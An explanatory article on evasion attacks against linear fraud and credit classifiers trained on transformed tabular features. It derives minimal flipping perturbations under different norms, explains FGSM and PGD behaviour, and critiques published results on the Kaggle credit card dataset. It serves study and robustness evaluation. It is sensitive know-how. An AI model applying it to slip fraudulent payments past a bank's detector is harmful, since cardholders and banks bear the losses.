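# Adversarial evasion attacks on linear classifiers trained on anonymised or transformed tabular features

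## What are transformed features, linear classifiers and evasion attacks?

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In card fraud, the input is a payment record, and a successful attack gets a fraudulent payment past a classifier that would otherwise have flagged it. Many such classifiers use tables whose columns hold values derived from the bank's original records, such as a rescaled amount, a cardholder's average spending over the past month, or a combination of many fields under a name like "V14". Researchers can edit these values directly in a file, but a fraudster with a stolen card can change only the payment, and the bank's processing then determines how the values change.

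### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. With x for the list of features, w for the weights and b for the constant, the total is the score:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to past records with known labels. Suppose a toy fraud model uses the number of payments on the card today (weight 0.5) and whether the payment is abroad (weight 2), with a constant of −4 and a threshold of 0. A fifth payment of the day, made abroad, scores 2.5 + 2 − 4 = 0.5, and the model flags it. The same payment at home scores 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and goes through.

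Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The two toy payments get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.18. Since the probability always rises with s, a cut-off on the probability is also a cut-off on the score. For example, p = 0.5 corresponds to s = 0, and p = 0.8 to s ≈ 1.39. A linear support vector machine classifies using the score alone. To evade either model, an attacker has to move the score across the cut-off.

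Choosing the cut-off is a business decision. *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) gives the best cut-off, if correct decisions cost nothing, as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed fraud. A bank that loses 99 times as much on a missed fraud as on a false alarm should therefore flag every transaction with a fraud probability above 1%. A low cut-off also makes evasion harder, because the attacker must push the score further down.

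The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, written by a team at the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB), treats random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees, as the state of the art in performance. It covers logistic regression, a linear classifier, for its simplicity and interpretability. According to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), logistic regression and its close relatives remain dominant in estimating the probability that a borrower defaults, mainly because regulated settings favour, and sometimes require, interpretable models. Surveys of "AI" in banking don't reliably measure how common linear models are. In a November 2025 newsletter on the methods of 13 banks, the ECB noted that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

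Interpretability depends on the columns as well as the model, though. Anyone can understand a decision explained by a weight on "payments today", but a weight on "V14" is meaningful only to someone who knows what went into V14.

### Transformed features

The original fields of a payment include the amount, time, card limit, terminal and merchant category. The Fraud Detection Handbook gives two reasons why models rarely receive these fields unchanged: most learning algorithms need real numbers, and added variables often improve detection. Data owners who publish their tables also transform the fields to conceal the original data.

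**Standardisation** subtracts a column's mean from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation. If amounts average 88 with a standard deviation of 250, a payment of 338 becomes 1. Anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can recover the original values.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** transforms many columns together. It subtracts each column's mean, then finds the first axis, the direction in which the records vary most. Each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones, until there are as many axes as columns. A record's new features are its coordinates on these axes, z = Uᵀ(x − μ), where x is the original record, μ holds the column means and the columns of U are the axes. The axes are unit-length eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. The new features are uncorrelated, and the variance of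 each is the matching eigenvalue.

For example, suppose the two fields are the amount of a payment and the cardholder's usual spending, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The first axis points along (1, 1)/√2, has variance 1.8, and roughly measures how large the payment and the usual spending are together. The second points along (1, −1)/√2, has variance 0.2, and measures how far the payment exceeds the cardholder's usual spending. A record with values (2, 1) becomes (2.12, 0.71). Anyone who has both coordinates, U and μ can reverse the rotation exactly.

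Analysts often keep only the first few axes. Dropping the second one here discards a tenth of the total variance, and the best reconstruction of the record is then (1.5, 1.5). Every record that differs from it only along the dropped axis gets the same number. The dropped axis may also matter for the task, because PCA ranks directions by variance and doesn't use the fraud labels. Here, that axis captures unusually large payments by modest spenders, which are useful evidence for a fraud model.

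**Aggregation** replaces or supplements the data from a single payment with a summary of the card's history. Dal Pozzolo lists the average expenditure over the last week or month, the number of transactions in the same shop and the number per day. Banks often compute these features in advance from past transactions, then join them to the new payment. A fraudster's current payment can change such a feature only by a limited amount, because the cardholder's earlier behaviour largely determines it.

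**Masking** removes a column, renames it or replaces its contents with a code. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, Bourla (2026) uses a large e-commerce dataset from the payments firm Vesta. He removes the location columns and combines six identity fields, including device model, operating system, browser and screen resolution, into a single keyed hash, a code that others cannot easily turn back into the original values.

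Organisations usually publish data in these forms to protect privacy, but they also have commercial and security motives. Bourla blames the scarcity of shared transaction data on both privacy regulation and competition between payment companies. Dal Pozzolo says fraud datasets are typically not public partly because fraudsters could use openly discussed detection tools to test their own strategies.

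### The Kaggle credit card dataset

Much of the research on attacking fraud detectors uses one table, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015). It describes 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 are frauds. The data came from a collaboration between ULB's Machine Learning Group and the payments company Worldline, and the ULB team put the table on Kaggle, a data science website, in 2016. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) calls it the most widely used dataset in its field. Bourla was still using it for exploratory work in October 2026, but cautioned that it may look too simple for building a production-grade detector.

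Each row has 30 input features and a label. Time counts the seconds since the first transaction in the table, and Amount is the value of the payment. The other features, V1 to V28, are principal components, whose values have no obvious everyday meaning. In the first row, Time is 0, Amount is 149.62, V1 is about −1.36 and V3 is about 2.54.

The columns differ greatly in scale. Amount has a standard deviation of about 250, while the standard deviations of the V columns average close to 1, with a minimum of 0.33. A one-unit change is therefore large in a typical V column but trivial in Amount. Some researchers rescale columns before training, as *Credit Card Fraud Detection* does with Amount and Time. A one-unit change in a rescaled column then corresponds to a very different change in the original value.

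The information the owners withheld matters as much for the study of attacks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues cite confidentiality as their reason for not providing the original features or more background. They do not list the fields that entered the PCA or give their number. They also do not explain how categories such as merchant type became numbers, whether the fields were standardised before the rotation, or whether there were components beyond the 28th. They omit the axes U and the means μ as well. Nobody can reverse the transformation without the original data and the fitted PCA model, as Hayat and Magnier (2025) point out in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* when they criticise a study that claimed to do so from the components alone.

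Time and Amount are the only features that PCA did not transform, which suggests that V1 to V28 do not contain the amount itself. They may well contain quantities derived from it, such as the cardholder's average spending. Dal Pozzolo's thesis describes such aggregates as a standard part of fraud detection, but the public table has no cardholder identifier from which to recompute them. It is therefore unknown whether a fraudster who lowers the amount would also change V1 to V28. The thesis also describes the rows as a subset of online transactions, which the dataset's own description does not mention, so results on them may not apply to payments in shops.

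### Evasion attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote a taxonomy for NIST, the US standards agency, that covers privacy, poisoning and evasion attacks. A privacy attack extracts information, for instance about the training data. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. An evasion attack alters the record that the model classifies, without changing the model itself.

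*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) argues that poisoning a card fraud detector is hard. The training set is generally not accessible online, and payment systems process so many transactions a day that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough to affect the model. For evasion, fraudsters only need to make a payment, which they already do.

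An attacker usually wants to cause errors in only one direction. A fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to pass as genuine and gains nothing if a genuine payment looks fraudulent. Likewise, a loan applicant wants a model that predicts default to return a low score. Both try to bring the score below the threshold.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, which for a linear classifier means the weights, the constant and the threshold. A black-box attacker has only queries, outputs or a substitute model. Lunghi and colleagues describe a crude black-box attack in which fraudsters compromise a batch of cards, make test payments and learn from the ones that go through. They use "grey box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights. Transformed features can limit even a white-box attacker,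 who may know every weight on V1 to V28 but not how to make a payment with a lower V14.

The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes that the attack adds to a record, so the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers cap its size with a budget, ε, measured in one of several norms. For changes of 3, −4 and 0 in three features:

- the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 7;
- the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the change, is 5;
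- the L-infinity norm, the largest change in any one feature, is 4.

Some attacks instead minimise the number of features changed (here 2), often written L0. The choice of norm matters more as the number of features grows. An attack that moves all 30 features of the Kaggle data by 1 has an L-infinity norm of 1, but an L2 norm of about 5.5 and an L1 norm of 30. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a common attack in this literature, also moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the model's loss.

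Researchers developed many of these attacks on images, where almost any small change to the pixels still gives a valid image. Payment records are more constrained. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an amount cannot be negative and that aggregated features depend on the account's past use. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) treats some variables as non-editable and also tries to keep the altered record from looking odd to the people who review payments. A perturbation of transformed features is feasible if some permitted change to the original fields would produce it, so its norm alone does not determine whether it is feasible.

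### Recall, precision and accuracy

Dal Pozzolo gives an example with 10,000 transactions, 100 of them frauds, and a classifier that labels 99% of each class correctly.

| | Actually fraud | Actually genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,801 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of frauds that the classifier flags (99 of 100, or 99%). Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are frauds (99 of 198, or 50%). Accuracy is the share of all payments that the classifier labels correctly (9,900 of 10,000, or 99%). A classifier that flags nothing would also reach 99% accuracy here, and 99.83% on the Kaggle data.

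For the same reason, accuracy is nearly useless for measuring an attack. Suppose an attacker alters the frauds in the table so that only 50 of them still trigger a flag. Recall falls from 99% to 50% and precision from 50% to 34%, but accuracy only falls from 99% to 98.5%. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in an FGSM attack on logistic regression trained on the Kaggle data, where recall dropped from 0.92 to 0.56 and accuracy stayed at 0.99.

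The whole table has 492 frauds, so a test set of one fifth holds about 98, and each missed fraud lowers recall by about one percentage point. Recall before an attack may also be inflated. To offset the shortage of frauds, many researchers add synthetic ones by interpolating between real ones, and Hayat and Magnier found several studies that did so before splitting the data into training and test sets. Near-copies of the same fraud can then end up in both sets. When Hayat and Magnier deliberately made mistakes of this kind with a very simple neural network, it reached a recall of 99.9%.

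## How does an attacker compute the change that flips a linear classifier?

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear classifier can calculate the smallest change that gets a flagged record past it. A model with three features is enough to show how. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), its constant is b = −1 and its threshold is 0. A fraudulent record x = (1.5, −1, 1) scores

s = 2×1.5 + (−1)×(−1) + 0.5×1 − 1 = 3.5,

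and logistic regression gives it a fraud probability of 0.971. When the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ.

The change in score, w·δ, doesn't depend on the record, so a perturbation that lowers one fraud's score by 2 lowers every fraud's score by 2. For the record above, the attacker needs w·δ to reach −3.5 with as small a δ as possible.

### The gradient and its direction

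Attack software usually works through the model's loss, because the same code then runs on any differentiable model. For a record with label y (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine), the logistic loss is

J = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, and the derivative of the score with respect to feature i is the weight wᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the record is

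∇J = (p − y)w.

In the example, p − y = 0.971 − 1 = −0.029, so the gradient is (−0.059, 0.029, −0.015). The loss rises if the attacker lowers the first and third features and raises the second.

Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, p − y is negative for every fraud and positive for every genuine record. The gradient therefore points along −w for all frauds and along +w for all genuine records, and only its length varies. An attacker can compute the direction once and reuse it on every stolen card. A neural network's gradient generally points in different directions for different inputs, so the attacker would have to compute it for each one.

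FGSM keeps only the signs of this gradient, so for a fraud the perturbation is δ = −ε·sign(w). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the method for neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the loss as linear near the input. They note that the method is exact for logistic regression, where it finds the most damaging perturbation that moves no feature by more than ε.

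### The largest fall within a budget

If feature i can move by at most ε, its contribution to the change in score, wᵢδᵢ, can't go below −ε|wᵢ|. It reaches that minimum when the feature moves by ε against the sign of its weight. An L-infinity budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once. This lowers the score by a total of ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε times the L1 norm of w.

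Other budgets make the features compete for a shared allowance, but the answer has the same form. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·u can take over all vectors u of size 1 or less, where the budget's own norm measures the size of u. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, list the pairs that matter here: the dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the L1 norm is the L-infinity norm. By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation of size ε can lower the score by more than ε times the dual norm, and some perturbation always achieves that bound. So, writing t for the threshold,

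largest fall in score = ε × (dual norm of w),

smallest flipping budget = (s − t) / (dual norm of w).

The first formula suits an attacker who has a fixed budget and wants the lowest possible score, while the second suits one who wants to cross the threshold with the least change. Chan (2020) compares the two attacks in lecture slides that prove the L-infinity case. The attacks differ only in how far they move the record.

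A record moved by exactly the smallest flipping budget lands on the threshold, so an attack has to go slightly further. For this reason, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 in its experiments. In the example, that brings the score to −0.07.

### Three norms, three altered records

The L1 norm of w is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the **L-infinity** flipping budget is 3.5/3.5 = 1. The attack moves every feature by 1 and produces the record (0.5, 0, 0).

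**L2.** The shortest straight line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which means moving along w itself. The perturbation is

δ = −(s/‖w‖₂²)w = −(3.5/5.25)w = (−1.33, 0.67, −0.33),

and its length is 3.5/√5.25 = 1.53. The altered record is (0.17, −0.33, 0.67). Features with larger weights move further, in proportion to the weight.

DeepFool uses this projection to attack neural networks. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, projects onto the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so the first projection reaches the boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the corresponding first-order rule for models in general, with the local gradient in place of w.

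The L1 norm measures the total absolute change across all features. To minimise it, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, because each unit of change there lowers the score most. Here that is the first feature, which must change by 3.5/2 = 1.75. The altered record is (−0.25, −1, 1), with the other two features unchanged. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, define evasion as minimising this norm.

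Each perturbation is the smallest only in the norm it was built for:

| Attack | Perturbation | L-infinity size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−1, 1, −1) | **1.00** | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| L2 | (−1.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 1.33 | **1.53** | 2.33 |
| L1 | (−1.75, 0, 0) | 1.75 | 1.75 | **1.75** |

A budget of 1.6 would therefore be more than enough in L-infinity, just enough in L2 and too small in L1. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) needed a common norm to compare linear support vector machines, which they attacked in L2, with neural networks, which FGSM attacks in L-infinity. They modified FGSM by replacing the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 length. On a linear classifier, this modified FGSM moves the record in the same direction as the L2 projection.

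The three attacks follow from one general result. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis that gives the nearest point on the decision boundary in any Lp norm with p ≥ 1. The size of the change in feature i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L-infinity, q is 1 and all features change by the same amount. For L2, q is 2 and features change in proportion to the size of their weights. As p approaches 1, q grows without limit and the change concentrates in the feature with the largest absolute weight.

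A stricter cut-off increases the flipping budget. A bank that flags every payment with a fraud probability above 1% has a score threshold of ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. The score of the fraudulent payment in the example must then fall by 8.1 instead of 3.5, which raises its L-infinity budget from 1 to 2.31.

An analyst can calculate recall under attack without altering any records. A fraud stays flagged as long as its score exceeds the threshold by more than the budget ε times the dual norm of the weights. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition for L-infinity attacks. Suppose the three-feature model also catches frauds that score 1 and 7. These flip at L-infinity budgets of 0.29 and 2, so recall on the three frauds drops to two thirds, then one third, then zero as the budget grows. Recall never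 rises with a larger budget, and it reaches zero once the budget exceeds the amount needed to flip the highest-scoring fraud.

### Why repeated steps add nothing

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step of FGSM with many small ones. As *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it, each step moves the input by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects the result back into the permitted region if it falls outside. PGD is much more effective than FGSM on neural networks, because the gradient changes direction as the input moves and PGD recomputes it at each step.

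On a linear classifier, the direction of the loss gradient doesn't change from step to step, so several small steps achieve no more than one large one. With a budget of 1 and four steps of 0.25, every step changes the record by (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and the score falls from 3.5 to 2.625, 1.75, 0.875 and 0. The record ends at (0.5, 0, 0), the same point FGSM reaches in one step. The gradient grows longer by a factor of about 17 between the first record and the last, but the sign function discards its length. Further steps would push the features beyond the budget, and the projection would bring them back to the same point.

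PGD can do worse than FGSM if its steps are too few or too small. Three steps of 0.25 use only 0.75 of the budget and leave the score at 0.875, so the fraud is still caught. Many implementations start from a random point within the budget. A feature that starts at the wrong end of its allowed range has to move 2ε, so the steps must add up to twice the budget to guarantee the best result.

Sign steps also suit only L-infinity budgets. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a PGD update that takes the sign of the gradient and then projects, typically onto an L-infinity or L2 region. On the three-feature model with an L2 budget, this update tends to move every feature by the same amount and needs a budget of 1.73 to flip the fraud's label, while steps along the gradient itself need only 1.53.

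Han and Rubinstein observe that gradient descent quickly finds the global optimum on linear models. Their experiments are on support vector machines with curved boundaries, where the same method can get stuck in flat regions or move away from the boundary. If PGD performs poorly on a linear classifier, the cause is therefore usually the settings, the constraints or the arithmetic.

### Many small weights

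Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. If a model has n features whose weights average m in absolute value, an L-infinity attack that changes each feature by at most ε can lower the score by up to εmn. The effect on the score can therefore grow in proportion to n, even though the limit on each feature's change stays the same.

Suppose the three-feature model gains 350 more columns, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Their values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On ordinary records, most of their contributions cancel, so together they typically shift the score by only about 0.19. But an attacker can change every column in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up. The new columns add 350 × 0.01 = 3.5 to the L1 norm of the weights, which doubles it, so a fraud that scores 3.5 now flips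 at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 instead of 1. The L2 budget falls only from 1.53 to 1.52.

Random noise is a poor attack. If each feature moves up or down by ε at random, the average change in score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the L2 norm of w. The aligned attack, which moves each feature by ε in whichever direction pushes the score the desired way, changes the score by ε times the L1 norm. With n features, this change can be up to √n times the standard deviation from random noise. The ratio is at most 5.5 for the 30 features of the Kaggle credit card data, and at most 28 for the 784 pixels of a small image.

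Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in such images. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of those altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The digits remain readable even after a change of a quarter of the full range, because each pixel mostly records whether there is ink.

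In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain adversarial examples. According to Langenberg and colleagues' summary, they argue that linear classifiers can be trained to resist these attacks and that problems with more dimensions are not necessarily more sensitive. Tanay and Griffin attribute the vulnerability to boundaries that tilt so that they lie close to the data.

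The formula for the flipping budget supports their claim about dimension. Replacing each column of the three-feature model with 100 identical copies, each with a hundredth of the original weight, gives a model with 300 features but leaves every score unchanged. The L1 norm is still 3.5 and the L-infinity budget is still 1. Extra features make the classifier easier to evade only if they increase the dual norm by a larger proportion than they increase the distance between the frauds' scores and the threshold. Columns with small weights and little real information do this. The number of columns is therefore a poor guide to vulnerability, and an analyst who has the model can instead compute the ratio of the distance to the threshold to the dual norm.

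### Features the attacker cannot change

Some features, such as the cardholder's spending last month, are out of a fraudster's reach. A mask forces δᵢ = 0 for them. Their weights still count towards the record's score, but they no longer help the attacker, so they drop out of the dual norm:

smallest flipping budget = (s − t) / (dual norm of the weights on editable features).

If the attacker cannot change the first feature of the example, the editable weights are −1 and 0.5, with an L1 norm of 1.5, and the required L-infinity budget rises from 1 to 3.5/1.5 = 2.33. The altered record is (1.5, 1.33, −1.33). In L2 the budget roughly doubles, from 1.53 to 3.13. In L1 it doubles exactly, from 1.75 to 3.5, because the attacker has to use a feature with half the weight in magnitude. If a mask fixes every feature with a non-zero weight, no budget is large enough.

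The attacker has to change the remaining features by more than the ordinary attack does, to make up for the ones the mask removes. Computing the ordinary L-infinity attack and then restoring the fixed features gives (1.5, 0, 0), which scores 2 and still triggers a flag.

Limits on values have a similar effect. Suppose the first feature is still fixed and the third can't go below 0. The third feature can now lower the score by only 0.5, so the second must lower it by 3, and the L-infinity budget rises again, to 3. The altered record is (1.5, 2, 0). FGSM followed by clipping, which resets any value outside its limits to the nearest permitted one, still finds the best attack here, because each feature has a separate range.

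With an L1 budget, the attacker changes features in order of absolute weight, starting with the largest. If the first feature is editable again but can't go below 0, the attacker lowers it by 1.5, which reduces the score by 3, then raises the second feature by 0.5. The total change is 2, compared with 1.75 without the limit.

Rules that link several columns need a more general method. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version of PGD whose projection enforces both the budget and the conditions that make an input valid. If the classifier is linear and so are the rules, such as "the average can't exceed the maximum", an L1 or L-infinity attack is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. A PCA rotation also links the columns, since one original field can contribute to all of them.

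### Units and scaling

An L-infinity budget of 1 allows every column to change by up to 1, regardless of the column's units. If the first feature in the example is the amount in hundreds of euros, a value of 1.5 means €150, and the L-infinity attack lowers it by 1, or €100.

If the amount is recorded in euros instead of hundreds of euros, the feature becomes 150 and its weight becomes 0.02. Every score stays the same, but the L1 norm of the weights falls from 3.5 to 1.52, and the flipping budget rises to 2.30. The altered record is (147.70, 1.30, −1.30). The smallest L∞ attack now takes €2.30 off the payment instead of €100 and moves the other two features more than twice as far. The L1 attack, which previously changed only the amount, now changes only the second feature, raising it by 3.5.

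Fok and colleagues used a budget of 2.2 in their FGSM attack on the Kaggle data. In the fraudulent transaction they print, the attack shifted Time by 2.2 seconds, Amount by 2.2 currency units and each of V1 to V28 by 2.2. That shift is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for Amount, about two standard deviations for a typical V column, and more than six for the one with the smallest spread.

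For images, the precision of the data is a natural reference for the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that precision, such as 1/255 of the range for a pixel stored in 8 bits. The columns of a table have no common precision. An amount is precise to a cent, and a principal component can have as many decimals as the software prints.

One remedy is to give each feature its own scale, cᵢ, and require |δᵢ| ≤ εcᵢ. The largest fall in score is then ε(c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + …). If cᵢ is the column's standard deviation, a budget of 1 lets every feature change by up to one standard deviation, as it would on standardised data. With scales of 100, 1 and 1, the euro version of the example returns to its original budget of 1. Setting cᵢ to 0 fixes a feature, so masks are a special case. However, standard deviations measure how unusual a change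 is, and an attacker may care more about what they lose by making it. For example, a fraudster who halves a payment loses half the money, even if the smaller amount looks ordinary.

### When the computed gradient is zero

Mathematically, the gradient (p − y)w is zero only if all the weights are zero, but rounding can make it zero on a computer. Multiplying the weights and constant of the three-feature model by 12 gives w = (24, −12, 6) and b = −12. With a threshold of 0, the new model makes the same decisions as the old one and has the same flipping budgets. But the fraud now scores 42, and its probability differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that close to 1 and rounds it to 1. The software then computes p − y = 0 and a gradient of (0, 0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the record unchanged at any budget, and the classifier looks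 perfectly robust.

For a logistic function computed in the usual way, this rounding begins at a score of about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic and about 17 in 32-bit. It affects confidently detected frauds far more than confidently cleared payments. A genuine record that scores −42 has a fraud probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which a computer can store accurately because it is close to 0 rather than 1.

Researchers have repeatedly met this problem in neural networks. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a defence that pushed a network's internal values to extremes. It found that attacks failed only because the gradients were numerically zero, and that a more stable calculation made the attacks work again. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that taking the sign of the gradient doesn't help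 once the whole gradient has rounded to zero.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same failure in models with no defence. They trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One neural network appeared to stay 64% accurate even when the attack could set every pixel to any value, which is impossible for a classifier that depends on its input. When the attack used the difference between the two classes' scores instead of the usual loss, accuracy fell to zero. Their linear support vector machine produced no zero gradients on the ordinary bubble images, and both versions of the attack gave identical results on it. The support vector machine's software turned the scores into a probability for each class, and in that setup the gradient stays nonzero as long as the smaller probability is above zero.

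For a linear classifier, the attacker can avoid zero gradients by using the score instead of the probability, because the score's gradient is w everywhere. This also works for support vector machines. Their usual training loss, the hinge loss, is exactly zero for any fraud that scores above 1, so its gradient there is zero even with perfect arithmetic. Yu and colleagues instead keep the usual probability-based loss but rescale the scores before computing it, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

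In Fok and colleagues' fraud detection results, logistic regression's recall stayed at 0.56 for every attack budget they tried above 2.2. An exact attack on a linear classifier can't level off there if features can take any value, because each increase in the budget lowers every fraud's score further, until none is flagged. Fok and colleagues suggest that large perturbations make records unrealistic and easier for anomaly detectors to spot, or carry them past the boundary to where further change has no effect. Neither suggestion explains why logistic regression still flagged more than half of the frauds. Zero gradients would explain it, because the attack never moves a fraud whose computed probability is exactly 1. A cap on feature values in the attack software would also explain it. Fok and colleagues tested neither explanation, but in both cases an exact attack with the same budget would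 leave recall at 0.56 or lower.

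## How can the label change when the amount and time barely move?

Fok and colleagues show one fraudulent payment before and after an FGSM attack made their logistic regression classify it as legitimate. The amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, a change of 2.2, which was the most the attack allowed. The other 29 columns also moved by 2.2, some up and some down.

| Column | Before | After | Standard deviation in the dataset | Change in standard deviations |
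|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 48,884.0 | 48,886.2 | 47,488 | 0.00005 |
| Amount | 19.73 | 17.53 | 250 | 0.009 |
| V1 | −2.14 | −4.34 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| V14 | −3.46 | −1.26 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| V17 | −7.14 | −4.94 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| V28 | −0.15 | −2.35 | 0.33 | 6.7 |

The attack moved all 30 columns by the same number, 2.2. This is a tiny amount of time or money in this dataset but a large change in a principal component, so Time and Amount look untouched. Fok and colleagues instead conclude from the "nearly unchanged" Time and Amount that the attack targets "abstract feature spaces rather than raw transaction details".

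### What the direction of each change reveals

FGSM moves each column of a fraudulent record against the sign of that column's weight, so the printed record shows the signs of the model's weights. Amount fell, so larger payments raise the fraud score. Time, V14 and V17 rose, so their weights are negative and lower values in those columns raise the score.

The size of a weight doesn't affect how far FGSM moves its column. If the weight on Amount were a thousand times larger, FGSM would still have moved Amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and every V column by 2.2. A column with almost no influence on the score moves as far as the most important one, so we can't tell from the altered record which columns the attack "targets" or which ones mattered.

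The printed example also doesn't show how much change this fraud needed, because FGSM, as Fok and colleagues define it, uses the full budget on every record. Recall fell steadily as they raised the budget towards 2.2, so smaller steps must have been enough for some frauds. They do not report the smallest step that would have changed this one's label.

### How large is a step of 2.2?

PCA orders its components by variance, so the standard deviations in the dataset of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues fall from 1.96 for V1 to 0.33 for V28. A step of 2.2 is more than one standard deviation in all 28 components and more than two in 20 of them. The step moves V28 from half a standard deviation below its mean to seven below.

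A few extreme payments inflate the standard deviation, which makes it an imperfect measure here. They have less effect on the width of the middle half of the values. In summary statistics on Jovian, a data science learning site, the middle half of V23 lies between −0.16 and 0.15, so a step of 2.2 is about seven times that width. The middle half of the amounts lies between 5.60 and 77.17, so the same step is about 3% of that width.

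The 2.2 step in V28 can take an ordinary value far outside the usual band, even though it is less than 5% of the column's full range. That range runs from about −15 to 34, and the most extreme payments set both ends, so comparing the step with it makes the step look much smaller.

The fall in Amount from 19.73 to 17.53 is negligible compared with the differences between payments, but it is 11% of the original payment. A fraudster would lose that share on every such payment.

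A step of 2.2 in each of the 28 V columns has a combined L2 length of 2.2 × √28 = 11.6. The variances of these columns add up to 30.7, so the root-mean-square distance of a payment from the average payment is √30.7 = 5.5. The attack moves the record about twice that far. The root-mean-square distance between two payments picked at random is 7.8, so the altered record is further from its original than unrelated payments usually are from each other.

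This fraud was already unusual before the attack, at a distance of 10.7 from the average payment, mostly because of its V17 value of −7.14. The attack increased that distance to 11.4. It brought V14 and V17 closer to their means but pushed V27 and V28, which had been ordinary, more than six standard deviations below theirs.

The changes in the V columns are large in this record because the attacker chose a large step. Fok and colleagues suggest that small changes can have large effects on these columns because they come from PCA, but a PCA rotation doesn't magnify changes. It preserves their lengths when it keeps every component, and dropping components can shorten them but not lengthen them.

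### Which columns lower the score?

Each column lowers the score by the size of its weight times the size of the step. Fok and colleagues don't print their weights, but Verma and Dhar's *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2024) lists all 30 for another logistic regression on the same data. Their sizes suggest that this model used the columns in their original units and order.

With these weights, the best attack using a step of 2.2 lowers every score by 14.84. The third column below shows where some of that fall comes from. The last column repeats the calculation for an attack that moves each feature by one standard deviation instead.

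| Column | Weight | Fall from a step of 2.2 | Fall from a step of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | −0.804 | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| V14 | −0.654 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| V17 | −0.473 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| V28 | 0.027 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Amount | −0.0060 | 0.013 | 1.50 |
| Time | −0.00007 | 0.0002 | 3.36 |
| All 30 columns | | 14.84 | 12.19 |

The label can change while Amount and Time barely move because the score is a sum, and the 28 V columns, which have moderate weights, each move by a large step in the direction that lowers it. With a step of 2.2, Amount and Time together account for less than 0.1% of the fall in the score, and the V columns account for the rest.

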